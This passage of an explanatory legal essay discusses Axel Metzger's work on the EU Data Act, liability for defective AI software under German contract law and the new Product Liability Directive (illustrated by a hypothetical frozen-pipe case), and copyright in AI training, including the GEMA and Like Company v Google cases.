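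The economists Martina Eckardt and Wolfgang Kerber (2024) treat access, use, sharing and exclusion as a bundle of separate rights that the law can give to different people, so it need not choose between ownership and access. Kerber's criticism of the draft was the opposite of Metzger's. He feared that manufacturers would get every permission they wanted at the sale and keep their practical control. If most farmers sign whatever contract comes with the tractor, Kerber's fear is more realistic for them, while Metzger's fits buyers of whole fleets.

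Bertin Martens, an economist at Bruegel, accepted that exclusive control over data can harm competition, but argued in a 2023 working paper that parts of the draft would harm it too. He criticised, among other things, charges for third-party access, the ban on using data to develop competing products and the exclusion of gatekeepers. All three remain in the final act in some form. Like Metzger, Martens wanted economic reasons for the rules, but he wanted the data to flow more freely, so doubts about the act's economics do not always favour manufacturers.

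### Since September 2025

Metzger ended the 2024 chapter by remarking that one could see from September 2025 whether the act opens up markets as intended. It remains unclear how many farmers or other users of connected products have asked for their data since then. The duty to build in direct access has applied for less than three months, and Article 13 will not apply to certain long-running older contracts until September 2027.

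Work on model contracts has progressed further. Metzger had warned that neither model terms nor default rules were ready, and had recommended a set of principles from the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute as a starting point. The digital package of November 2025 included model terms on data access and use (European Commission, 2026). These voluntary terms cover dealings between manufacturer and user, user and third party, and manufacturer and third party. A small repairer can now start from a neutral draft instead of the manufacturer's.

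The same package contained the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend several digital laws. The European Commission (2025) wants to repeal most of an older regulation on the free flow of non-personal data and consolidate the rules on data intermediaries, which help others to share data. The proposed change on trade secrets matters more for the tractor. At present, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out, a manufacturer may refuse access to protect trade secrets only in exceptional circumstances, and must show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. The Commission would also allow refusal where there is a high risk that the secret will leak to companies in countries with weaker protection. The manufacturer would still have to notify the authority of a refusal, according to another firm, Taylor Wessing.

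EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposes the Omnibus and rejects its description as a technical clean-up. It wants any final text to preserve user control and fair competition. Some governments think the proposal does too little for manufacturers. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 against the votes of Germany, Austria and Estonia. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, Germany mainly criticized the text for protecting trade secrets too weakly.

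Austria now supports Metzger and Schweitzer's earlier objection. It wants manufacturers to be able to use non-personal product data more easily to train and test AI and to improve products, according to a government statement, APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026). The European Law Institute proposes replacing Article 4(13) and (14) with a separate provision on the data holder's own use. It also wants to redraft Articles 8 and 12, among others, to remove errors and ambiguities, which might settle whether a repairer can challenge a price after signing. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, after which it can negotiate a final text with the Council. Until that text becomes law, the tractor maker still needs the farmer's agreement to use the tractor's data to study its gearboxes.

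## Artificial intelligence: liability for defects and copyright in training

Metzger appears to have published nothing on AI liability or the new Product Liability Directive in 2025 or 2026. His closest work is on sections 327 to 327u of the German Civil Code, which do not single out AI but apply to it as they do to any other software. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's list of his publications includes a long commentary on these sections and a 2021 essay on how consumers can enforce them.

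### A frozen pipe

Suppose that after 9 December 2026 a family subscribes to a newly launched AI heating controller. They pay a retailer €8 a month for the software, which another company developed, and run it on a small home computer that also holds their photos. In February, while they are away, an update makes the program classify frost as warm weather and turn off the heating. A pipe freezes and bursts, causing €14,000 of damage to floors and walls. The update also deletes the photos, and a data recovery firm recovers half of them for €900.

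The family's contract is with the retailer. A heating controller that turns off the heating in a frost clearly does not meet the conformity requirements of section 327e. Section 327f also obliges the retailer to provide the updates that keep the product in conformity, in this case for as long as the subscription runs, even though only the developer can write them.

The family can't look inside the model to find out what went wrong, but they only have to show that the heating went off when it shouldn't have, not why. If a one-off purchase proves faulty within a year, section 327k presumes that it was faulty from the start. For a subscription, the presumption covers the time the service has run so far. The presumption doesn't apply if the family's own computer was incompatible and the retailer had told them the requirements beforehand.

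They can demand a free repair within a reasonable time. They can end the contract if the repair fails or if the fault is serious enough to justify ending it immediately. They can also keep the controller and reduce the price, but the reduction for two faulty weeks would be only about €4. If they had provided personal data instead of money, there would be no price to reduce, but they could end the contract even over a trivial fault.

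The €14,000 is a claim for damages, which the Digital Content Directive leaves to national law. In Germany the retailer has to pay unless it shows that it was not at fault, and a retailer that had no part in writing the update may well be able to show that. The family could answer that the retailer used the developer to perform its own duty to update, so the developer's fault counts as the retailer's under section 278. German courts generally reject this argument when a shop sells ordinary goods. It is stronger for updates, because the retailer itself owes them month after month. Still, the contract rules that Metzger has written about most are a reliable help to the family with the €4, but much less so with the €14,000.

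### What the developer owes

The Product Liability Directive fills much of this gap. The family can sue the developer, as the manufacturer, without a contract and without proving fault. They have to prove that the controller was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

The directive covers the damage to the house. It also covers the cost of recovering the photos, because it includes the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally, so a wedding photographer who lost a client's pictures would get nothing under it. The directive doesn't cover the controller itself, so any claim for the subscription fee is still against the retailer.

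| Loss | From the retailer, in contract | From the developer, under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty controller | Repair, about €4 off the price, or an end to the contract | Nothing |
| Water damage, €14,000 | Yes, unless the retailer shows it was not at fault | Yes, without fault |
| Photo recovery, €900 | Yes, unless the retailer shows it was not at fault | Yes, without fault |
| Photos lost for good | Little, since German law rarely pays for sentimental value | Little, for the same reason |

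The family can't collect the same money twice. Under the outgoing German act, they would also have had to bear the first €500 of the property damage.

Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the product had no defect when it came onto the market. The developer could have argued that the controller worked perfectly until February. The new directive removes this defence where the defect lies in an update under the manufacturer's control, or in the lack of an update needed for safety. Latham & Watkins' *Neue EU Produkthaftungsrichtlinie tritt in Kraft* (2024) points out that courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. A controller that a hacker could easily switch off might be defective even if it regulates the heating well.

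The directive also makes proof easier. Once the family has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the logs of what the update did. The court presumes a defect if the developer refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm.

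According to slides on the reform by the medical technology association BVMed (2026), the old German act still governs products put on the market up to 8 December 2026. That act would normally cover a family's claim over a controller from November, even if the faulty update arrived in 2027. The directive's preamble makes an exception for updates that substantially change a product, because the changed product counts as new.

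Germany transposed the directive more slowly than expected. The Bundestag held its first reading on 4 March 2026, according to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026). BVMed expected parliament to finish by the end of May, but the final vote came only in October.

### Wagner's assessment and the withdrawn proposal

Gerhard Wagner, a liability specialist and Metzger's colleague at Humboldt, has written with him on platforms and data markets. In *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, Wagner (2025) considers the directive's importance hard to overstate and calls it a complete overhaul of its 1985 predecessor. In a statement to the Bundestag, he lists among its main changes the inclusion of software and related services, the liability of sales platforms, and what he calls the *Dynamisierung*, or making dynamic, of the concept of defect. A court no longer judges a product only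 by its state when it left the factory, so the February update counts. These are Wagner's views, and his articles with Metzger on other subjects are no evidence that Metzger shares them.

The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have helped some people whom the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. Suppose an employer's AI wrongly rejects a job applicant, who loses a year's salary. The Product Liability Directive doesn't help her because she has no injury, damaged property or lost data. She would have to prove that the employer was at fault and that the fault led to the rejection. As Meyer and Krumm describe it, the proposal would have eased that proof for high-risk AI systems through disclosure and rebuttable presumptions. The Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the MEP who led the European Parliament's work on it and is sometimes confused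 with Metzger, opposed the withdrawal.

Meyer and Krumm add that the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, creates no claims for damages either, but courts can use the duties it sets out to decide how careful a company should have been. That gives the applicant a standard to hold the employer to, though she still has to find out what the system did.

### Why Metzger turns to copyright for journalism

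Metzger spoke directly about AI and the press in his October 2025 talk. He described newspapers whose digital subscriptions make up for only part of their lost circulation, while nothing makes up for the lost advertising. He argued that newspapers had long managed with little copyright protection because whoever had a story first had it to themselves for a while. Now anyone can copy a story within seconds, and search engines and social networks show parts of articles and link straight to them, bypassing the publisher's home page.

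Metzger distances himself from the publishers' associations, which by his account have spent twenty years citing lost revenue as a reason for stricter copyright. His own argument for copyright is that it gives creative people the economic freedom to decide for themselves and makes decentralised coordination possible. A reporter and a publisher, or a publisher and an AI company, can agree on who uses an article and at what price, without a ministry having to choose which journalism deserves money.

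The alternatives seem weaker to Metzger. Relying more on online advertising means collecting more data, which changes what newspapers publish, and data protection specialists criticise the "pay or consent" model. Newspapers could be funded from taxes, as opera houses are, but this could make them dependent on politicians, and in Germany the federal states are responsible for media policy. He wondered whether paying private media out of broadcasting fees would create problems that are hard to contain. Rules against fake news soon conflict with freedom of expression.

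Metzger found stronger copyright "less hopeless" when compared with the alternatives than when considered alone. He rejected leaving journalism to the market, because a democracy cannot risk losing it to creative destruction. He concluded that copyright can help save journalism but will not be enough by itself.

This kind of argument depends on how fairly it treats the alternatives. Norway and Denmark have subsidised newspapers for decades and still rank near the top for press freedom, so a country can manage the risk of newspapers depending on politicians. Copyright also protects only how a journalist writes the news, so it can bring in licence fees for articles but cannot restore the head start newspapers used to have.

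### Copies made abroad

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying that happens there. If a company copies a Munich newspaper's archive onto servers in Virginia, American copyright law determines whether the copying is legal. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, contrasts this territorial rule with the AI Act, which covers any model available to users in the EU and is also meant to apply to training done elsewhere.

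If the company had lawful access to the archive and made the copies in Munich, it could rely on the text and data mining exception and pay nothing, unless the publisher had opted out. For online content, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. Opting out allows the publisher to charge for a licence. However, the opt-out has no force in Virginia as a matter of copyright law.

At the end of his talk, Metzger asked the audience whether the right to control copying should extend to copies made abroad if the resulting products are offered in the EU. He also asked whether that would require amending the 2001 copyright directive or passing a new law. He didn't propose the extension himself. He had published two papers on territoriality in intellectual property in 2010.

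The advantage of applying European copyright to models trained abroad is that developers could no longer avoid it by choosing where to put their servers. Patent law has a similar rule, under which a patent on a manufacturing process also covers goods made directly by that process, even if the factory is abroad. But such goods come from one identifiable process, while a language model draws on millions of texts from many countries. The EU would also be penalising copying that may be lawful where it took place, and other countries could treat European companies the same way.

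Linda Kuschel, who spoke on the same panel, discussed a different solution, a statutory payment on what AI systems produce. It would apply equally to European and foreign providers without extending copyright to copying abroad. Companies would also pay when they earn money, rather than during training, when they have no income from the model yet. Kuschel acknowledged that it is difficult to work out the amount and divide it fairly. The payment still looks more practical than extending the reproduction right, because nobody would have to prove where a server stood.

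Metzger had also asked whether journalism should get its own rules or wait for a general reform. Kuschel questioned separate rules because it is unclear what counts as journalistic content and how a crawler would recognise it, and because AI can replace other kinds of writing too. She found it more promising to distinguish training from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot fetches current web pages and builds its answer from them. A chatbot that only summarises a fetched article produces no new information and leaves the model unchanged, which is a reason to keep RAG outside the exception.

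Another speaker, Malte Stieper, focused on the separate right that the EU's 2019 copyright reform gave press publishers over online uses of their publications. He thought this right could extend to platforms such as Facebook only if courts treat it as independent of ordinary copyright, and that even then it would not cover articles that publishers post there themselves. He also thought copyright cannot justify protecting information as such. This limits what Metzger's remedy can achieve, because much of what readers want from a newspaper is information.

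### The cases in Munich and Luxembourg

The Munich court LG München I decided *GEMA v OpenAI* in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025, less than a month after the talk. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, complained that OpenAI's models had memorised and reproduced song lyrics. Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) reports that the case concerned lyrics by nine German authors. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the court held that training a model that can reproduce works goes beyond mere analysis and interferes with the rightholders' ability to exploit those works. It also rejected OpenAI's argument that the users generate the outputs.

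The ruling, which is under appeal, does not settle the case of a model that has learned from a text but cannot repeat it. In *GEMA v Suno*, a later Munich case about an AI music generator, the court held that the exception covers AI training in principle but did not protect Suno, according to Conventus Law. Suno argued that obtaining the songs took complex prompting. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* notes that the court found the prompts simple and open-ended and attributed the result mainly to the model and its memorised training data.

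C-250/25, *Like Company v Google Ireland*, is the first case on generative AI before the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company runs Hungarian news portals and accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini chatbot and to answer users' questions. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini, when asked for a summary, described a 25-metre pool that the article did not mention.

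On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published his advisory opinion, which does not bind the court. He regards the questions on training as hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He nevertheless considers that the exception generally permits training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that developers must stay away from pirate sites and respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, as a valid way of opting out.

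Szpunar is stricter about answers built from freshly retrieved articles. These can infringe the publishers' right if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original. The facts themselves remain free to use. The dolphin summary probably doesn't follow the article closely enough to infringe, since so much of it was invented. Szpunar treats training and retrieval differently, as Kuschel had suggested, and like Stieper he refuses to give publishers control over news.

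Metzger's question about foreign copies came up at the hearing in March 2026. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, objected to Szpunar's questions there, which linked copies made abroad to outputs in the EU. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, places training outside the EU among the hypothetical matters on which he reserves the right to refine his views. If the judges follow him, they will leave the question open, and only the legislature could settle it soon.

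The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged the court to be cautious. It fears a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals supply AI as a service while creators still lack control and a fair share of the revenue. Metzger co-wrote a comment for the Society in 2020, but the Society's opinions express the view of a majority of its members, so this one cannot be attributed to him.

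In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) argues that Szpunar relies on publishers being able to bargain, which no competition authority has found. That assumption matters to Metzger's argument as well. If a publisher needs Google's traffic more than Google needs that publisher's articles, a right to refuse is worth little. Metzger seems to have seen the problem, at least for the short excerpts that search engines display, where he asked whether publishers need firmer competition law and whether a collecting society should negotiate for them. As of late November 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation, and the court has set no date for its judgment.
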